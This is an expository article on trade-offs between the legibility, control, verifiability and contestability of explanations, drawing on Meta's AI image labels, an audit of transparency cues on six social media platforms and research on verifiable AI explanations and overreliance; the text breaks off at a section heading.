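# Trade-offs between the functions of explanations: legibility, control, verifiability and contestability

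## The four functions of an explanation

Companies that run automated systems often attach short explanations to what those systems produce. Social media platforms note why they recommended a post, lenders list their reasons for refusing a loan, and chatbots link to web pages in their answers. Such explanations can help people understand a decision, change what the system does next, check whether the decision is right, or challenge it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, call these four functions legibility, control, verifiability and contestability, and use them to sort the explanations that six social media platforms show their users. Much of the disagreement about explanations is over whether the four functions are compatible, or whether a design that improves one damages another.

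### A real picture under the wrong label

Suppose a photographer uses a retouching tool to remove one speck of dust from a picture she took at a lake, then posts it. An hour later, the picture appears in her followers' feeds with the label "AI-generated".

Real photographers had much the same problem in May 2024, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began to label pictures "Made with AI". PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reported that Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji got the label although, by his account, he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. A street scene in Istanbul got it after an AI tool removed a speck of dust. Meta was relying on industry-standard signals of AI use, and later acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*,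 that pictures with minor retouching could carry them too.

To see what the label does for the photographer at the lake, we can ask whether she can tell what the platform decided, whether she can change what happens next, whether she can check the decision, and whether she can get the platform to reverse it.

*Legibility* is how far a user can understand what was decided and on what stated ground. The bare label is only partly legible. She can more or less tell what the platform decided, but the label doesn't say why. A detector may have scored the image, a marker in the file may have triggered the label, or another user may have reported her. A label can also be legible and wrong, as this one is, so her followers will understand the platform's verdict and come away with a false belief about the lake. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc describes a milder version of this problem. A generic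 "AI-generated" label covers both a retouched photograph and an image that a model made from scratch, and people who see it tend to assume that AI made the whole image.

*Control* is how much a user can change what the system does next. The label alone gives her none. A platform could add some with a field where she describes how she made the picture, or a button that lets followers ask for fewer AI images. Neither would establish whether the label is correct.

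*Verifiability* is how far a user can check, against evidence, whether an output or a stated reason is true. The photographer knows that the picture is real because she was at the lake, but she cannot check the platform's reason for classing it as artificial. Her followers can check neither. If the platform added the sentence "Our systems found signs of AI in this image," the decision would be more legible because she would have a reason for it, but she still could not test that reason. A link to the file's edit history would improve verifiability, because anyone who opened it could see that it contained only one small retouching step.

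*Contestability* is how far a person affected by a decision can challenge it and get someone to review and correct it. A complaint form that nobody reads does not count, and neither does a review that cannot change the outcome. Contestability can exist without the other functions. For example, a platform could give a user an appeal button without telling them what they are appealing against.

Control and contestability are the easiest pair to confuse because both tend to appear on screen as buttons. Instagram's rules of December 2026 offer one of each. The platform will stop recommending realistic AI-generated content that its creator has failed to label, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. According to the Meta post quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, a creator whose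 post Instagram has flagged can get back into recommendations either by declaring that she made the content with AI or by requesting a review. The photographer could recover her audience at once by making the declaration. That would be control, since it changes what the system does next, but her declaration would be false. Only a review would let her contest the decision itself. She would have a good case, because Meta does not require labels on minimally edited images. Instagram also concedes that its systems may make mistakes, and Hutchinson notes that wider enforcement could bring more false positives.

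### Names for the parts of the interface

A *transparency cue* is a visible interface element that discloses or explains an automated decision, or lets the user act on it. Examples include the label on the lake picture, a "Why am I seeing this?" panel and an appeal button. Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) use almost the same term in *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*. They surveyed 515 adult social media users in the United States and collected screenshots of the cues in their feeds. Most of the cues referred to behaviour, either the user's own or other people's.

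A *provenance label* is a short notice of where content came from or how it was made, such as "AI-generated" or "Sponsored". It is the simplest kind of cue and often appears alone, but two additions can make it more useful. A *traceability hook* is a link from a cue to a record the user can inspect, such as a log, a public archive or the edit history of the lake picture. A *consequence statement* is text that states what a control will change, how widely and for how long. Without it, a follower who presses "see less" under the picture cannot know whether he has muted one image, one photographer or a whole class of images, or for how long.

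Cues also differ in how easily people can reach them. *Interaction depth* is the number of user actions needed to reach an explanation, disclosure or control. A label on the post has a depth of zero. According to Meta's help page in April 2026, content with signals of AI modification had no label on the post itself, but users could find an explanation by opening the options menu. This spares a photographer who retouched one speck from a misleading public label, but followers who never open the menu don't learn about the retouching.

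People have used the word "transparency" for all of this. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon et al., 2023) sets out seven definitions from different fields, ranging from plain-language disclosure of how a company collects data to the details another team would need to reproduce a system's performance. It argues that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other as a result. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga et al., 2020) finds that the term is also used for explainability, inspectability, traceability and verifiability, and warns against equating transparency with accountability. Under the definition it adopts, accountability requires a forum that can question the decision-maker and pass judgement, and a decision-maker who may face consequences. By that standard, the label on the lake picture provides one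 kind of transparency but no accountability.

Lists of what explanations are for are older than the four-function scheme. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, for example, distinguished seven aims for explanations in recommender systems in 2007. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels think tank on regulation ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), derived five purposes from European law:

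- contestability;
- empowerment of users and redress of information asymmetries;
- control over system performance;
- evaluation of individual results;
- transparency of public administration.

The CERRE list largely overlaps with the four functions, but the terms do not match exactly. Contestability means the same in both, and evaluation of individual results is close to verifiability. The CERRE list places control, as the four-function scheme defines it, under empowerment, and uses "control over system performance" to mean overseers making sure that the whole system works properly. It has no separate entry for understanding. The think tank treats explanation as a means to human control and human rights, so on its view people gain little from understanding a decision they can do nothing about.

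### What it means to lower a function

A critic who says that the label "lowers verifiability" may mean that the label gives nobody a way to check it, that a better label would have given them one, or that people can now check less than they could before the label appeared. Evidence for one of these complaints is often not evidence for another.

A *function gap* occurs when a cue serves one function but leaves another unserved, without making it worse. For example, the label may help people understand the decision without changing their ability to check it. A *trade-off* is a change that improves one function and makes another worse than it was before. A designer can fill a gap by adding something, such as a link or an appeal form, but with a trade-off the designer has to find out whether the loss was necessary.

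A trade-off is *avoidable* if another feasible design does better on at least one function and no worse on the rest. It is *unavoidable* if no feasible design does. (Economists would say that the unavoidable case lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without a cost in another.)

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Ten photographers have posted real pictures that the platform has wrongly classed as AI-made. Each score is the number of photographers who succeed at one of four tasks: stating what the platform decided and why (legibility), changing how the picture next appears (control), checking the classification against a record of edits (verifiability), and getting the error corrected (contestability). At the start there is no label. The platform shows each photographer a partial edit history of her file and displays an origin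 note that she can rewrite freely. We assume that the platform can build only the four designs in the table.

| Design | Legibility | Control | Verifiability | Contestability | Compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Plain label, everything else kept | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Function gap |
| Label that replaces the edit history | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Avoidable trade-off |
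| Label with a full, locked record | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 | Unavoidable trade-off |

The plain label raises legibility from 2 to 7 and changes nothing else. Six of the ten photographers cannot check the classification, the same number as before.

When the label replaces the edit history, verifiability falls from 4 to 1. This loss is needless, because the plain label achieves the same legibility with the history still on the screen. Researchers who compared only this design with no label would find a trade-off and might attribute it to labels in general rather than to the layout.

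The locked record raises verifiability to 9 by publishing every edit. To make the record dependable, the platform stops photographers from rewriting the origin note, which lowers control from 5 to 2. No other design in the table scores as high on verifiability, so any design that beats this one on another function does worse on verifiability, and the platform has to choose between them. Contestability stays at 1 in every row, so all three labels are weak on that function.

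The verdict on the locked record depends heavily on the assumption that the table is complete. If an engineer found a way to let photographers add comments to the record without altering it, and control returned to 5, the trade-off would turn out to have been avoidable. Even many failed designs do not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, since one working design would refute the claim. The strongest claims in the field therefore deserve some caution. CERRE, for instance, holds that there will always be a trade-off between ease of understanding and accuracy and completeness, since simplifying a text means leaving things out. That is hard to dispute for a single notice that people read in a few seconds. It is less clear for a short notice that links to a full record, because anyone who wants the omitted detail can reach it with one click.

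A better design may also shrink a loss without removing it. In that case, we ask again whether any feasible design improves on the new one.

### The test for a trade-off

Meta's response to the photographers' complaints shows why a label's wording alone cannot establish whether a trade-off has occurred. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents the company's case study, Meta changed "Made with AI" to "AI info" to cover content that people had made or merely edited with AI tools. The new label fits a retouched photograph better, but it may tell viewers less about a fully generated image. Finding out whether viewers understood less after the change would require asking them.

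Testing for a trade-off means comparing how well the function is served with and without the cue, for the same group of users and the same task. In the lake example, a researcher could show the picture with its label to a random half of a group and without the label to the other half, then ask everyone to find out whether the picture is a photograph. If the people who see the label understand the platform's decision better but do worse at checking, the label has traded verifiability for legibility. If they check equally well, there is at most a gap. Counting how many cues link to evidence can reveal gaps across a whole platform but not trade-offs, because it doesn't compare users who see a cue with users who don't.

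The users have to be the same because a cue can help one group and hinder another. A detailed edit log might give the photographer the evidence needed for an appeal but distract a follower scrolling past. CERRE notes more generally that what an explanation should contain depends on people's time and expertise and on the stakes of the decision. The task also has to be the same because people treat identical cues differently when browsing than when investigating a suspected fake.

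What the researcher measures also matters. Asking people whether they feel in control is risky because, as Mei and colleagues point out, users who accept a privacy notice may falsely believe they have control over their data. It is safer to give people a task and see whether they can do it. Verifiability needs particular care, because people may stop opening links once a label is added, even if every link is still there. Fewer clicks together with more wrong judgements would show a loss, but fewer clicks alone would not, since a follower who has read a correct label has less reason to check.

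## The view that readable cues crowd out checking and challenge

Some critics argue that a short, readable explanation can leave people worse off. A user who has read why a post appeared in her feed may feel that she knows enough and stop looking for evidence. A company that has labelled the post may feel that it has done its duty and never build a way to appeal. If so, legibility crowds out verifiability and contestability. The critics have good evidence that readable cues seldom come with anything to check or any way to object, but much less evidence that the cues cause this.

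### Why seeing a system may not help anyone govern it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes the reasoning behind most calls for transparency, which is that observing a system gives people insight into it, and that this insight lets them govern the system and hold someone to account for it. The paper lists ten limits of this ideal, and most of them are ways that one of these steps can fail.

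People can sometimes see all of a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app put a racist label on pictures of Black people, engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Systems that keep learning are even harder to understand, because their full source code and training data would show only how they worked at one moment.

Understanding can also fail to produce accountability. Exposure works on people who can be shamed, but Ananny and Crawford observe that data brokers have so far proved more powerful than calls for openness. They also object that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience for what a company discloses.

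So far, these are arguments that transparency falls short. They describe a function gap, since a user who can read an explanation but do nothing with it is no worse off than a user with no explanation. Ananny and Crawford go further and point out that disclosure can hide things, as when an organisation that has to share its records prints them all out and leaves the reader to search hundreds of reams for anything incriminating. Disclosure can also create what they call, in a phrase of the accounting scholar David Heald, a "transparency illusion", in which people expect an accountability that disclosure cannot deliver. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, makes the same charge more bluntly, saying that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the real politics at stake.

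False hope could lead users to stop checking because they already have an answer. It could also lead companies and regulators to stop building or demanding anything better because a disclosure already exists. *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, criticises companies for treating labelling as a compliance deliverable and considering the job done once a disclosure exists somewhere, although a label helps only if people notice it, understand it and draw the right conclusion from it.

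Researchers need different evidence for these two kinds of damage. They can audit interfaces to see what companies have built, but they need an experiment to find out what users have stopped doing.

### An audit of six platforms

Guo and Wei audited the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, looking for cues in the feed, the menus on posts and ads, the pages about advertisers, and the settings for personalisation and governance. To count as a cue, an element had to concern a recommendation, an advertisement or a governance decision, such as a warning or an enforcement notice. It also had to offer a reason or source, a route to more information, or something the user could do. They left out developer documentation and ordinary buttons with no connection to an algorithm. For each cue, they kept a screenshot and a record of every step needed to reach it.

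This produced 210 cue instances. Merging the ones that shared the same wording and steps left 74 distinct types.

They coded each instance on three groups of attributes. *Design form* covers where a cue appears, whether it appears unprompted, how long it stays on screen and how many steps it takes to reach. *Information content* covers the kind of decision, the kind of explanation and how specific it is. It also covers whether the cue has a traceability hook, and whether it concerns one item, the user's account or the whole system. *User agency* covers what the user can do, whether she can contest the decision, and whether the cue includes the consequences of acting. The "AI-generated" label on the photographer's lake picture would count as an always-on governance cue about a single item, with no linked record or user action.

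Only 18% of the cues appeared beside the decision. Another 49% were behind an overflow menu or an information panel, at a median depth of two actions. A further 24% were in settings, at a median depth of four, and 9% were on documentation pages, at a median depth of five.

Most cues gave either a source, such as sponsorship (46%), or a reason (41%), and 13% described how the mechanism works. Evidence was much rarer, with 14% of cues including a traceability hook and 6% linking to a public repository such as an ad library. More than half (55%) offered the user no action. Another 29% let users hide a post or see less of something, 11% let them change a preference, and 5% let them contest the decision. Only 9% stated how widely or for how long an action would apply.

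Guo and Wei conclude from these codes that 82% of the cues support legibility, 14% support verifiability and 5% support contestability. They give no matching figure for control, but the content and preference actions together come to 40%.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of decision:

| | Recommendation or ranking | Advertising | Governance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue instances | 114 | 67 | 29 | 210 |
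| Distinct types | 41 | 23 | 10 | 74 |
| Visible at the point of decision | 10 (9%) | 24 (36%) | 4 (14%) | 38 (18%) |
| With a traceability hook | 8 (7%) | 17 (25%) | 4 (14%) | 29 (14%) |
| With a way to contest | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (31%) | 11 (5%) |

Recommendations, which users see every time they open an app, have the weakest cues overall. Most of these cues are readable (86% support legibility), but 58% are behind a menu and 33% are even further away, in settings or on a portal. Hardly any offer a record or an appeal.

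### Compliance by displacement

Guo and Wei call this pattern "compliance by displacement". A platform can truthfully say that it explains its recommendations while putting the explanation where few people will see it. To take invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people see a recommended post, and that three in ten of the people who reach any screen go on to the next. If the explanation were a label on the post, all 1,000 would see it. The same explanation would reach about 90 people if it were two steps away, about eight if it were four steps away in the settings, and about two if it were five steps away on a documentation page.

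The audit doesn't show how many people give up at each step. The step counts may also understate the effort, since they measure the path to a cue the researchers had already found, whereas an ordinary user has to discover that it exists. Still, interaction depth is a practical measure because anyone with a phone can count the steps. Guo and Wei propose that auditors use it to check whether people can get at an explanation.

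The phrase "compliance by displacement" suggests an intent to evade, which the counts cannot establish. A designer might also put a paragraph of explanation behind a menu because phone screens are small.

Controls have a similar weakness, since 86% of the cues that let users act do not state the consequence. Guo and Wei warn of "placebo controls", buttons that people press without learning what the platform will do or for how long. Finding out whether such buttons change anything requires testing real feeds.

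Displacement is also a problem for the idea that readable cues make users complacent. About 172 of the 210 cues were legible, and the same number were away from the point of decision, so at least 134 must have been both legible and displaced (172 + 172 − 210 = 134). "Legible" in the audit evidently means readable once somebody has found the cue. Cues inside a menu cannot make a user complacent if the user never opens it, so for most of this sample any crowding out would have to happen on the company's side. The company could point to the hidden panel when a regulator asks about transparency, and feel less pressure to build a log or an appeals process. This is plausible, but testing it would require a study of how companies and regulators make decisions.

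### Predicted effects of eight design choices

Alongside the counts, Guo and Wei publish a table predicting the direction in which each of eight design choices should move the four functions. They do not explain each row, but they give reasons for some of the predictions in their general discussion. For the rest, we have to work out what would need to happen for the prediction to come true.

The crowding-out view depends most on the row for an always-on provenance label that states only where the content came from. Guo and Wei predict that such a label raises legibility, leaves control about the same and lowers contestability. Legibility rises because the label sits where the user is already looking. The closest they come to explaining the drop in contestability is their remark that platforms present provenance labels, short reasons and preference dashboards as a single story about transparency.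 People who accept that story may assume the label is all the accountability available and never look for a way to object. The same assumption could stop them from checking whether the label is true, and experiments on labels can test this.

They make these predictions for the other seven choices:

| Design choice | Legibility | Control | Verifiability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue buried in an overflow menu | Lower | Lower | Same | Same |
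| Cue moved to a documentation portal | Lower | Lower | Higher or same | Same |
| Personalised reason with no record behind it | Higher or same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Traceability hook | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| Control placed beside the content | Higher | Higher | Same | Same |
| Explicit consequence statement | Higher | Higher | Same | Same |
| Explicit route to report or appeal | Same | Same | Same | Higher |

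Menus and portals both put extra steps between the user and the explanation when she wants it, and she may give up before she understands the decision or finds the control. A portal has room for archives and long documents, so the few people who get there may be able to check more than they could in a menu.

A personalised reason such as "Because you watch cooking videos" may satisfy a user, but Guo and Wei caution that her satisfaction is no evidence that she had a way to check it. They also make a stronger prediction, that verifiability will fall. That would require the user to check less, or less well, than she would have if given no reason.

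Traceability hooks increase only verifiability, because a record does not by itself make the decision easier to read, and a log of past recommendations does not change the next one.

Placing controls beside the content gives users more control, because they can act without searching through menus. It may also make the platform more legible, since users can tell from a button for seeing less of a topic that the platform sorts posts by topic.

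With a consequence statement, a user learns, for example, that "see less" mutes one account for 30 days. The user then understands the system a little better and can press the button knowing what it will do.

Appeal routes are predicted to let someone challenge the decision without affecting the other functions of an explanation. This may understate their effect, because a reviewer who has to answer an appeal may also have to state a reason.

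The table does not state the baseline for each design, and the baseline seems to change from row to row. A cue in an overflow menu cannot make a decision less legible than no cue would, so "Lower" must mean lower than if the same cue appeared on the post. For a traceability hook, the natural baseline is the same cue without the link. For the always-on label, the predicted fall in contestability is a trade-off if the baseline is no label, but only a function gap if the baseline is a fuller cue that includes an appeal button.

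Even if we accept every prediction, the table gives the crowding-out view only limited support. Three of the eight choices could pair a gain with a loss: the always-on label, the personalised reason with no record, and the documentation portal. The portal would reduce legibility and might improve verifiability, which is the reverse of what the critics fear. Burying a cue in a menu only does harm, and the remaining four choices bring gains without losses. A designer who worried about the label could therefore keep it and add a traceability hook and an appeal route. If the effects add up, these additions would offset the losses, and the trade-off would be avoidable. Labels and a route of challenge can be introduced together, as in Instagram's December 2026 rules, which include an option to request a review.

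A defender of the view can reply that these effects are not additive, because a user satisfied with the label will not press the appeal button beside it. That may be true, but the audit contains no data on what users do.

### What the counts can and cannot support

Guo and Wei acknowledge that they did not measure users' understanding or behaviour and could not tell whether the platforms' explanations were accurate. Every direction in their table is therefore a judgement, and some are more secure than others. It would be surprising if a link to a record made checking harder, but it is much less obvious that a label makes appeals rarer. A photographer who sees "AI-generated" on her picture learns that the platform has decided something about it, and she may appeal for that reason. If the platform had quietly shown the picture to fewer people, she might never have known there was anything to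 challenge.

The coding also involves judgement. In content analysis, two people usually code the same items separately and report how often they agree. Guo and Wei kept a log of ambiguous cases but report no such figure. This matters more for legibility, where coders can reasonably differ over whether a vague sentence helps anyone understand a decision, than for appeal routes and links, which are either on the screen or not. But even if a third of the cues coded as legible had been miscoded, the share would fall from 82% to about 55%, still far above 14% and 5%.

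Another weakness is that the percentages count instances, so a cue the researchers met in five places counts five times as much as one they met once. The results also depend on the device, region and account, and on which versions the platforms were testing. Guo and Wei describe the results as structured snapshots.

One of their most quotable findings looks like evidence of crowding out: 83% of the legible cues have no traceability hook. But 83% of about 172 is 143, which leaves 29 legible cues that do have one. The whole sample contains only 29 hooks, so every hook belongs to a legible cue. (Rounding does not affect this. The published percentages are consistent with 172 or 173 legible cues, and either way exactly 29 of them must have hooks.)

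| | With a traceability hook | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible cues | 29 | about 143 | about 172 |
| Other cues | 0 | about 38 | about 38 |

If making a cue legible tended to push out its evidence, we would expect hooks to be more common among the less legible cues. Instead, about 17% of the legible cues have a hook and none of the others do. The remaining 83% of legible cues give the user nothing to check, which is a large gap but not evidence of a trade-off.

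The pattern does not rule out a trade-off either. The coders may have been more willing to call a cue legible when it linked to a record, which would produce the pattern automatically. A label might also draw attention away from a different cue, such as a viewing history in the settings, and a count of what each cue contains would not show this.

A similar calculation works for control. According to Guo and Wei, 9% of all cues are both visible at the point of decision and actionable, which is 18 or 19 of the 38 visible cues, or about half. About 44% of the cues that users have to look for are actionable. Visible cues are therefore no less likely than hidden ones to be actionable, although the difference is too small to suggest that visibility helps.

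Comparing kinds of decision gives the view somewhat more support. Recommendation cues are legible 86% of the time and traceable 7% of the time, while advertising and governance cues combined are legible about 77% of the time and traceable 22% of the time. The more legible cues are less often traceable, as the view predicts. However, the kind of decision being explained could account for the whole difference. Platforms keep public libraries of advertisements and can link an ad to its entry fairly easily, whereas a record of why one person's feed put one post above another would be much more complicated to build and publish.

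Contestability raises the same problem. Advertising cues are the most visible of the three kinds (36%) and the most traceable (25%), yet none of the 67 offers a way to contest anything. Governance cues are less visible and less traceable (14% each), and 31% of them do offer a way. Recommendation cues are the least visible (9%) but are still almost never contestable (2%), so they don't fit the pattern that the other two kinds might suggest, in which visible, traceable cues drive out appeals.

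A simpler explanation is that platforms provide appeals where a decision has an obvious victim and an obvious remedy. A user whose post was removed can ask for it back. What a viewer who dislikes an ad would appeal for is less clear, and a button that hides the ad may be all she wants. If so, the low figure for advertising is less alarming than it first appears, but the governance figure is more alarming. Of the 29 governance cues, 20 gave no way to contest the decision, although governance cues are the most likely to concern a removed or restricted post. Some are general warnings rather than penalties, and 29 cues are too few to support a precise rate, but many of the cues where people would find an appeal most useful clearly lack one.

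Repeated audits could come closer to testing this view. Guo and Wei suggest auditing the same platforms at set intervals and tracking the median depth, the share of visible cues and the share with traceability hooks. If several platforms added readable labels and removed their logs in the same redesigns, that would be evidence of crowding out by companies. If labels spread while logs and appeals stayed as rare as before, the gap would have persisted without a trade-off. Repeated audits would still not measure whether users had stopped checking.

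### What users find in their own feeds

Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues surveyed people about the same kind of cue. The auditorsworked all the way through menus and settings, whereas the survey respondents reported the cues they found on their own feeds. Apart from the cues about behaviour, these were mostly notices that a post was sponsored. In their written answers, respondents criticised algorithms and called for more transparency.

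These users' complaints count slightly against the idea that readable cues make people complacent, since we might expect complacent users to be more content. But the researchers had asked them to look for cues and describe their experiences with algorithms, which could have made them more critical than usual. People who ask for more transparency in a survey may also scroll past the link that provides it. And we cannot learn from a survey of this kind what the same people would have thought or checked if their feeds had contained no cues.

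The survey suggests a correction to the audit's 14% figure for verifiability, which is the share of cues with a traceability hook. People can check parts of some explanations without a link. A user who reads that a post appeared because she follows an account knows whether she follows it. If the cue names a friend who commented, she can open the comments and look. The figure may therefore understate how much users can check. But they can usually check only whether the fact the platform cites is true, not whether it affected the decision. She may follow the account and still have been shown the post because an advertiser paid for it or because she lingered over a similar picture the night before.

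## The view that an explanation helps only if it can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider people who make decisions with advice from an AI system, such as a doctor who sees a suggested treatment. In their view, an explanation improves the decision only so far as it lets the person verify the recommendation. Describing how the system reached its answer does not help unless the description also shows whether the answer is right. This claim differs from that of critics of readable cues, who worry that a reason can stop people from checking.

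### How to tell whether an explanation helped

In many early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, which seemed to show that explanations work. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that these gains had appeared only where the AI system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the system 90%. Any text that persuades her to accept every recommendation will raise her accuracy to 90%, even if the text is nonsense.

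Researchers therefore look for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Someone who always agrees with the system can only match its accuracy. To get above 90%, the person in the example would have to catch some of the system's mistakes.

The other common measure is *overreliance*, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines as the percentage of the system's wrong answers that people accept. This measure can mislead on its own, because someone who rejects all advice scores zero. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, making people think before they saw the system's explanation reduced overreliance, but those people also rejected more of the correct advice.

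Measuring overreliance can also mean counting sensible behaviour as a mistake. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she would be wise to defer to the system, but on the rare occasion when it is wrong, her deference counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person and the system by their overall performance as a team.

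### The maze

Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers yes. Without an explanation, she would have to solve the maze herself to check the answer, so she can only trust the system or ignore it. If the system draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She then accepts the answer if the route is valid and searches for one herself only if it isn't.

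This can produce complementary performance even with a very poor system. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, which is slightly better than she would do alone and far better than the system. (This assumes that the pictures the system gets wrong are no harder for her than the others.)

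Now suppose the system explains its answer about the maze with a list of influential features, such as the number of openings near the exit. The list might accurately describe how the system made its guess, but she could not learn from it whether a route exists.

Most of the explanations that researchers have tested do little to help users check a system's answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that a system wrongly classes as positive. The system highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, which is plausible evidence for a positive review, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. To discover the mistake, a user has to read the whole review, which is the work the system was meant to save her. The same kind of highlighting works much better when the question is where Einstein was born, because a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives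 Ulm as his birthplace settles the question.

A list of features can sometimes expose a mistake. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But it may still be correct, and a doctor who rejects it has to start again from the scan.

### Why a bad route proves little

Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to what computer scientists call a *certificate*, a solution that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. An example is a colouring of the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Every known method of finding one can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but anyone who has a finished colouring can check it by looking at each connection once. Computer scientists call the hardest problems of this kind NP-complete. Solving a maze is not one of them, since a computer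 can search a maze quickly, but for a person there is a similar gap between finding a route and following one.

A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that runs through a wall does not prove that it has none, because there may be another way out. If the system answers that no route exists, it has no route to draw as proof. Similarly, a complete edit history of the lake picture would support the photographer, but a missing one would not show that AI made the picture.

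Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. If a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, a line to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not lead to complementary performance. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would, though the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

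### Twenty-nine results

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer:

| Could people verify the answer? | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes involved quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The 21 failures included predictions of reoffending, income and loan repayment, and 17 of them used lists or highlights of influential features. In the three unclear cases, the teams beat both partners, but so did teams whose members saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

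Fok and Weld's sorting fits the results very closely, but they knew the results when they did it. If we set aside the unclear cases and pick five of the other 26 results at random, the chance of picking exactly the five successes is about 1 in 66,000. That figure would be meaningful only if they had sorted the experiments without knowing the results. Some of their decisions could have gone either way. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave written reasons. Fok and Weld classed the reasons as checkable in the experiment that succeeded, where they were interactive, and as uncheckable in the one that failed. This may be right, since a person who can question a system has more ways to test it, but knowing the results could lead anyone to the same choice.

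The table also compares very different tasks. All five successes came from puzzles and questions with definite answers, while many of the failures came from tasks in which people had to predict what someone else would do. The type of task could account for much of the pattern, regardless of the kind of explanation people were given.

Some of the failures may also be due to the experiments more than to the explanations. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions and concluded that only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. A participant who doesn't know how the researchers will score her may do badly for that reason alone. If the studies in the table share this weakness, better-informed participants might have made better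 use of the same explanations.

A fairer test would rate how checkable an explanation is before anyone knows the result. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that could help with this. Another approach is to keep the task the same and vary only how easily people can check.

### Checking has a price

Vasconcelos and colleagues took the second approach in the maze experiments that Fok and Weld count among the five successes. They suspected that people accept wrong answers because checking them is not worth the effort, and that many earlier explanations had failed because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

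Suppose a system solves 80% of mazes correctly and each correct answer earns 50 cents. Someone who checks every answer and corrects every mistake gains an average of 0.20 × 50 = 10 cents per maze. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, she gains only 0.2 cents. A person who values the effort of checking at 3 cents should check in the first case but not in the second. Making the check easier could also persuade her to do it.

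The researchers ran five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. Its suggestions were correct 80% of the time in the main studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, as expected, because people could solve these mazes easily anyway. The researchers had predicted an improvement in medium mazes but did not find one. In the largest mazes, on a 50 × 50 grid, highlighting the route reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy.

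The explanation's format also mattered. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted line, and did no better than people who got no explanation. Fifteen participants saw a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, and their average overreliance was zero. That group was too small to give a reliable rate, but people evidently have little trouble rejecting a mistake they can see at once.

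As predicted, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They valued the highlighted route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

These experiments support a more modest version of Fok and Weld's theory, in which an explanation helps if it makes checking easy compared with doing the task. They are less direct evidence of complementary performance, because they mainly compared people with and without explanations, rather than comparing either group with people working alone. The conditions were also unusually favorable. Every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken route, whereas a real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The stakes were low,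 and some participants enjoyed the mazes.

If people check only when it takes little effort, putting a cue inside a menu should lower verifiability, contrary to Guo and Wei's prediction that it would stay unchanged. This is an inference, because the maze studies varied the effort of reading and not the number of taps, but extra taps probably discourage checking too.

### Understanding the system and checking its answer

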